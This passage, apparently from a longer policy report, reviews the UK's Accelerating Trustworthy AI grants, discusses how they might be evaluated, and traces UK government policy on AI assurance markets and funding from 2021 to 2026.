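The report's summary gives the programme's total as over 820 funded AI projects by the end of 2025, but its page on grants lists 417 projects and 824 supported organisations. The larger figure is probably the number of organisations, mislabelled as projects. A year earlier, Innovate UK had reported more than 450 projects and £73.8 million in grants. Grants then rose by only £0.8 million, so if the number of projects had grown to 820, the additional 370 would have received about £2,200 each on average.

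Innovate UK's anniversary article similarly misstates the funding for the 21 Phase 2 projects as £21 million, which was the budget for both phases together.

Even the correct totals measure only inputs and activity, including the £48.7 million of co-investment that the 2025 report adds. For other parts of BridgeAI, Innovate UK publishes figures closer to results: 60–70% of firms with vouchers reported lower costs, higher productivity or better efficiency, and 69% of small firms with a scientific adviser reported measurable progress. These figures are self-reported by firms that received the help free. For the grant competitions, the 2026 report gives only the amount of money and the numbers of competitions, projects and organisations. It also says that several funded innovations need longer support to reach the market, and that a lack of trust still keeps pilots from going into production.

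Neither Innovate UK nor UKRI appears to have published an independent evaluation of BridgeAI or the Technology Missions Fund. DSIT, by contrast, hired the research company Ipsos to evaluate a scheme that subsidised AI training, and published the early findings in *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026).

The evaluation of the UK Space Agency's International Bilateral Fund is a closer model, because that fund also had two phases. The evaluators used teams that had won Phase 1 funding but not Phase 2 to estimate what would have happened without the money. The same comparison is possible here, because about half of the 42 feasibility studies did not lead to a Phase 2 grant.

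Suppose that 15 of the 21 funded firms had a product on the market by the end of 2026. Many might have launched one without a grant, because Innovate UK had picked firms with good commercial plans. Comparing them with unfunded firms would help show the grants' effect. If 9 of the 21 unfunded firms had also launched a product, the grants could account for at most about 6 of the 15 launches, assuming the two groups started out equally strong. The funded firms were probably stronger from the start, since the assessors were trying to pick the better proposals, so the true effect would be smaller.

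Evaluators could reduce that bias by using the assessors' scores to compare only the consortia just above and just below the funding line. This would leave perhaps ten firms, too few for reliable statistics. Even a difference of 15 launches to 9 could be due to chance. With numbers this small, evaluators would probably learn more by finding out whether each unfunded firm built the product without the grant, built it later or dropped it.

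## How the grants fitted UK policy on AI assurance, 2021 to 2026

The UK government promised a roadmap for AI assurance in its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan published in September 2021. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body within government, published the roadmap that December. The CDEI wanted an industry that checks AI systems much as auditors check company accounts, and it listed six areas that needed work. The first was demand, because companies that buy and use AI had to understand the risks well enough to want evidence about them. Innovate UK opened its competition a year later and gave most of the money to suppliers.

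### Five principles and a market to help firms meet them

The government set out its approach to regulating AI in a white paper in March 2023 (DSIT, 2023). It planned to have existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields rather than pass a general AI law. The principles were safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning a way to challenge a decision and have it put right.

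Principles this broad do not show a firm how to comply. DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance*, a guide for businesses from February 2024, says the principles set out "what" AI systems must achieve, while assurance and technical standards help firms work out "how". If a regulator expects AI to be fair, for example, a firm using AI needs evidence that its system is fair. Many firms cannot produce that evidence themselves and would buy it from a market of assurance providers. In June 2023, DSIT had launched a public catalogue of case studies to show what assurance was already available, which it announced in *From principles to practice* (2023).

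DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response to the consultation on the white paper, includes a fictional case that shows where assurance might apply. An accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies buys a recruitment tool off the shelf, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who files a discrimination claim. The tool discriminates because a company outside the UK trained the underlying model on biased employment data. The law commonly holds the last firm in the chain liable, which in this case is the accountancy firm, even though it built neither the tool nor the model.

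DSIT used the case to show that liability can fall on the firm least able to fix the problem. The case also gives the accountants a reason to pay for an independent bias audit before they buy. A grant to the auditor could make that audit better or cheaper, though the accountants would still have to know they needed one.

The competition's idea of trustworthiness predates the white paper's and differs from it. The white paper does not list human oversight, one of the four parts in Innovate UK's briefing, as a separate item, and it adds accountability and contestability. That probably explains why UKRI's description of the Phase 1 projects replaced human oversight with accountability. The description does not include contestability, and none of the 21 Phase 2 titles refers to it.

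### Where the grants appear in the consultation response

DSIT's consultation response, published on the day of the Phase 2 awards, lists eight strands of work that would support the new approach. It places the £19 million under research and innovation, and assurance under a separate strand on public trust, along with the AI Standards Hub and the catalogue of techniques. According to the UK government's press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the purpose of the grants was to speed up deployment and raise productivity.

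Even on the day of the awards, the government did not present the competition as assurance policy. This was broadly accurate, since only about seven of the 21 projects were tools for checking AI.

The competition was also only loosely linked to regulators. In the same strand, UKRI promised to improve the links between regulators and its investments in AI research. DSIT named several of these investments, including Responsible AI UK and the Alan Turing Institute, but not the competition, whose consortium rules did not include a role for a regulator. Newton's Tree influenced the MHRA, but through the regulator's own AI Airlock programme.

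### Whether grants to suppliers create demand

The principles are voluntary, and regulators decide how to take them into account, according to the UK government's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024). Many consultation respondents saw benefits in a legal duty on regulators to apply them. DSIT preferred to stay flexible while the system was new, and kept the question under review.

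The government argued against new rules on the grounds that AI was developing quickly and nobody fully understood the risks or the best ways to reduce them. It said that rules made in a hurry would soon be out of date and that the burden on business could stifle innovation. It did set out early thinking on binding requirements, but only for developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems. These requirements would not have obliged a hospital or an insurer to have its AI checked, so they would have done little for the customers of most Phase 2 firms.

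*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, DSIT's November 2024 study of the assurance market, contains a better argument for waiting to require assurance by law. The technical standards for assurance providers were still in development. The department also cited a World Privacy Forum review, which found that about 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could cause harm. If the law had forced firms to buy assurance in 2024, some would have bought bad assurance and believed it was adequate.

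The study also has the best evidence on demand. It estimates that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,600 people and adding £1.01 billion a year to the economy. Eighty-four of the firms were specialists, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, although some of that rise may come from different ways of counting. Supply and demand were both below their potential. Spending on assurance could have been between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion higher, so the shortfall was large but its size is very uncertain.

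DSIT blamed the low demand for assurance on a lack of understanding. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% were comfortable showing that their AI complied with existing regulations. Nearly all respondents (98%) were familiar with risk assessments, but only 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Most buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputation.

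A grant can raise demand by lowering the price. Suppose an audit costs £20,000 and a grant allows the supplier to sell it for £10,000. A bank that thinks the audit is worth £12,000 will now buy it, but an accountancy firm that has never heard of bias audits still will not. DSIT's survey suggests that many firms are similarly unaware of assurance, so lower prices would not lead them to buy it.

The consortium rules brought suppliers together with possible customers, but Innovate UK paid part of the costs of some of these partners. Joining a subsidised pilot shows that a company is curious about a product, but it does not show that the company would pay for it.

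Demand for AI assurance was strongest where firms already had to manage serious risks. According to DSIT, specialist assurance firms sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and people who worked on self-driving vehicles knew about assurance from existing safety tests. This fits the Phase 2 results, in which all three winning health projects were tools for checking AI. Older rules and habits in these industries probably did more to create customers than the government's AI principles did.

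Innovate UK could have created some demand for assurance itself. If it had required each of the twelve projects developing AI products to spend 5% of an average grant on an independent test, assurance firms would have received about £540,000 of work. The tests would also have produced outside evidence on whether the products were trustworthy, evidence that is now hard to find.

Such tests would have addressed a concern raised in the market study's focus groups, where members of the public said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. AI developers were nonetheless the largest group of assurance suppliers, making up 225 of the 524 firms.

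### The case for requiring assurance

*Assuring growth*, a July 2024 briefing from the think tank the Social Market Foundation, proposed a three-year roadmap towards mandatory assurance standards, including an agreement with the EU and the United States. It also proposed £50 million for "pull mechanisms", such as prizes and milestone payments, which pay out only when a developer reaches a set technical goal.

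Innovate UK's grants covered a share of development costs whether or not the product succeeded, whereas a prize is paid only for a product that works. A prize for a monitor that detects a medical AI's errors, which the Newton's Tree dashboard cannot do, would cost the government almost nothing until somebody built one. But prizes favour companies that already have money, because a small firm has to pay for the work before it can win. They also do not guarantee any customers afterwards.

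Making standards mandatory after a three-year delay would give standards bodies a deadline and investors a reason to expect sales. The delay partly answers the objection that the standards are not ready, but the science might still not be ready in time. On the evidence in DSIT's own study, however, a purely voluntary market leaves out the firms that understand the risks least, and those may be the ones that most need checking.

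In February 2024 DSIT planned a minimum standard, AI Management Essentials, for companies that sell AI, and promised to consult on making it compulsory for suppliers to the public sector. By November DSIT had weakened the plan and was looking to build the standard into procurement policy "in the medium term". Because the standard was a self-assessment, suppliers could have completed it without paying for an independent check, even if it had been compulsory.

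### The 2025 roadmap and comparable funds

DSIT had planned to publish a roadmap for independent assurance by the end of 2024, but its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* did not appear until September 2025. The department identified four barriers: unclear quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about AI systems, and too little innovation. It also acknowledged that market incentives to invest in new assurance tools were weak, but it did not include weak demand, the CDEI's first concern in 2021, among the four barriers.

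To improve quality, DSIT chose to build a profession first, with a code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually certificates for individuals. It also considered certifying assurance methods or accrediting firms, but judged the market too immature for either. To support innovation, it announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

Neither the market study nor the roadmap mentions Accelerating Trustworthy AI. The omission from the roadmap is odd, because DSIT says there that the UK has few forums for collaborative research and development on assurance, and Innovate UK had just funded several such collaborations. One of them, TAIBOM, deals directly with the shortage of information about AI systems. At least four Phase 2 projects were due to finish in February or March 2025.

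DSIT did cite the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which it ran itself and which had less than a thirtieth of the funding of Innovate UK's competitions. The department may have known its own scheme better. It may also have seen most of Innovate UK's 21 projects as ordinary AI products.

| Scheme | Purpose | Money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Trustworthy AI, Phase 2 | AI products that people can trust, and tools for checking AI | £19 million | 21 consortia led by firms |
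| Fairness Innovation Challenge | New ways to audit AI for bias | Over £500,000 | Four teams |
| Responsible AI UK | Research on responsible and trustworthy AI | £31 million | A consortium led by the University of Southampton, which funds other researchers |
| Systemic safety grants | Research on the risks of AI spreading through society | £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase | UK-based organisations, up to £200,000 each |
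| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | New ways to assure highly capable AI | £11 million | No known grants to firms |

The Fairness Innovation Challenge is the closest to a pure assurance scheme. Its four teams worked on healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education, and DSIT encouraged them to work with regulators. DSIT reports that their solutions are publicly available, so other people can inspect them. The teams received an average of roughly £125,000 each, about a seventh of what a typical Phase 2 consortium received.

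Responsible AI UK had the most money but gave universities the leading role. Its awards can be very small. In January 2026 it shared close to £200,000 among 11 projects, an average of about £18,000 each. The projects brought together universities, NHS trusts, civil society groups and companies (RAI UK, 2026).

The AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the systemic safety grants with Innovate UK and a research council. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The grants were for research on dangers such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and the sudden failure of AI in the financial system, according to DSIT's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports 20 awards in the first phase.

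Accelerating Trustworthy AI was therefore the only one of the five schemes designed mainly to help firms bring products to market. It was also far larger than the other schemes open to small companies, which makes its absence from later policy more surprising.

### What happened to the £11 million

DSIT said the AI Assurance Innovation Fund would open for applications in spring 2026. In January 2026 the government instead announced a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund.

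DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official notice, values the contract at £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026, nearly as much as the £11 million fund. DSIT awarded it to NPL without competition, on the grounds that no one else had the technical means to do the work. If the contract comes out of the fund, about £500,000 is left for everyone else, roughly the budget of the Fairness Innovation Challenge. With VAT, the contract costs £12.6 million, more than the fund. DSIT may have added money or counted the centre separately, but the notice does not mention the fund.

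No grants to firms were publicly known by late 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry updated in July, lists no awards. *One year on* (2026), a programme from the technology trade association techUK for a meeting that September, still includes a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

The centre was also at an early stage. It asked the public for evidence until 9 October 2026 to help decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Its contract includes helping industry to develop and validate assurance products, so it could eventually test tools like those from Phase 2. Buyers such as hospitals and insurers currently have little means of telling good tools from bad ones, so reliable ways to compare them would help more than another tool would.

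### Policy and funding in 2026

Work to build an AI assurance profession moved faster. An AI Assurance Consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, launched in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK, a trade association, says demand is growing because investors ask for assurance evidence before they buy into a company, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams write AI governance into contracts. If so, demand can grow without a law requiring assurance. But techUK gives no figures, and its members include companies that sell assurance.

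Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think the state should do more to create customers for AI assurance. They want the AI Security Institute to help set assurance requirements for critical infrastructure, where the government may insist on British suppliers. The national accreditation service would then certify firms that meet the requirements, which would help those firms win private contracts too. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

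They also describe what can happen when oversight depends on companies' goodwill. The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. The dispute concerned the most advanced models, not hospital software, but firms that sell independent checks have the same problem when a developer refuses them access.

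Most of the new public money for AI safety went to the government's own work. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, more than six times the Phase 2 grants, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies, and a £25 million challenge fund for firms working on AI and cybersecurity.

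BridgeAI reportedly received a further £100 million in June 2026. HM Treasury announced a separate £100 million competition for AI start-ups that August (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026).

The government has kept the phased format for its Frontier AI Discovery and AI Champions competitions. In *AI Champions*, as in the 2022 scheme, only successful Phase 1 applicants can apply for Phase 2, and the later phases need approval from the Treasury and the responsible department. But the aims have changed. AI Champions seeks products that rest on strong scientific evidence and engineering breakthroughs and could create new markets, and Phase 1 has to show that the core approach works in practice. Its statement of aims does not include trust, although applicants may still have to address it elsewhere in the form. In 2022, Innovate UK would fund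 only projects that clearly contributed to trusted and responsible AI.
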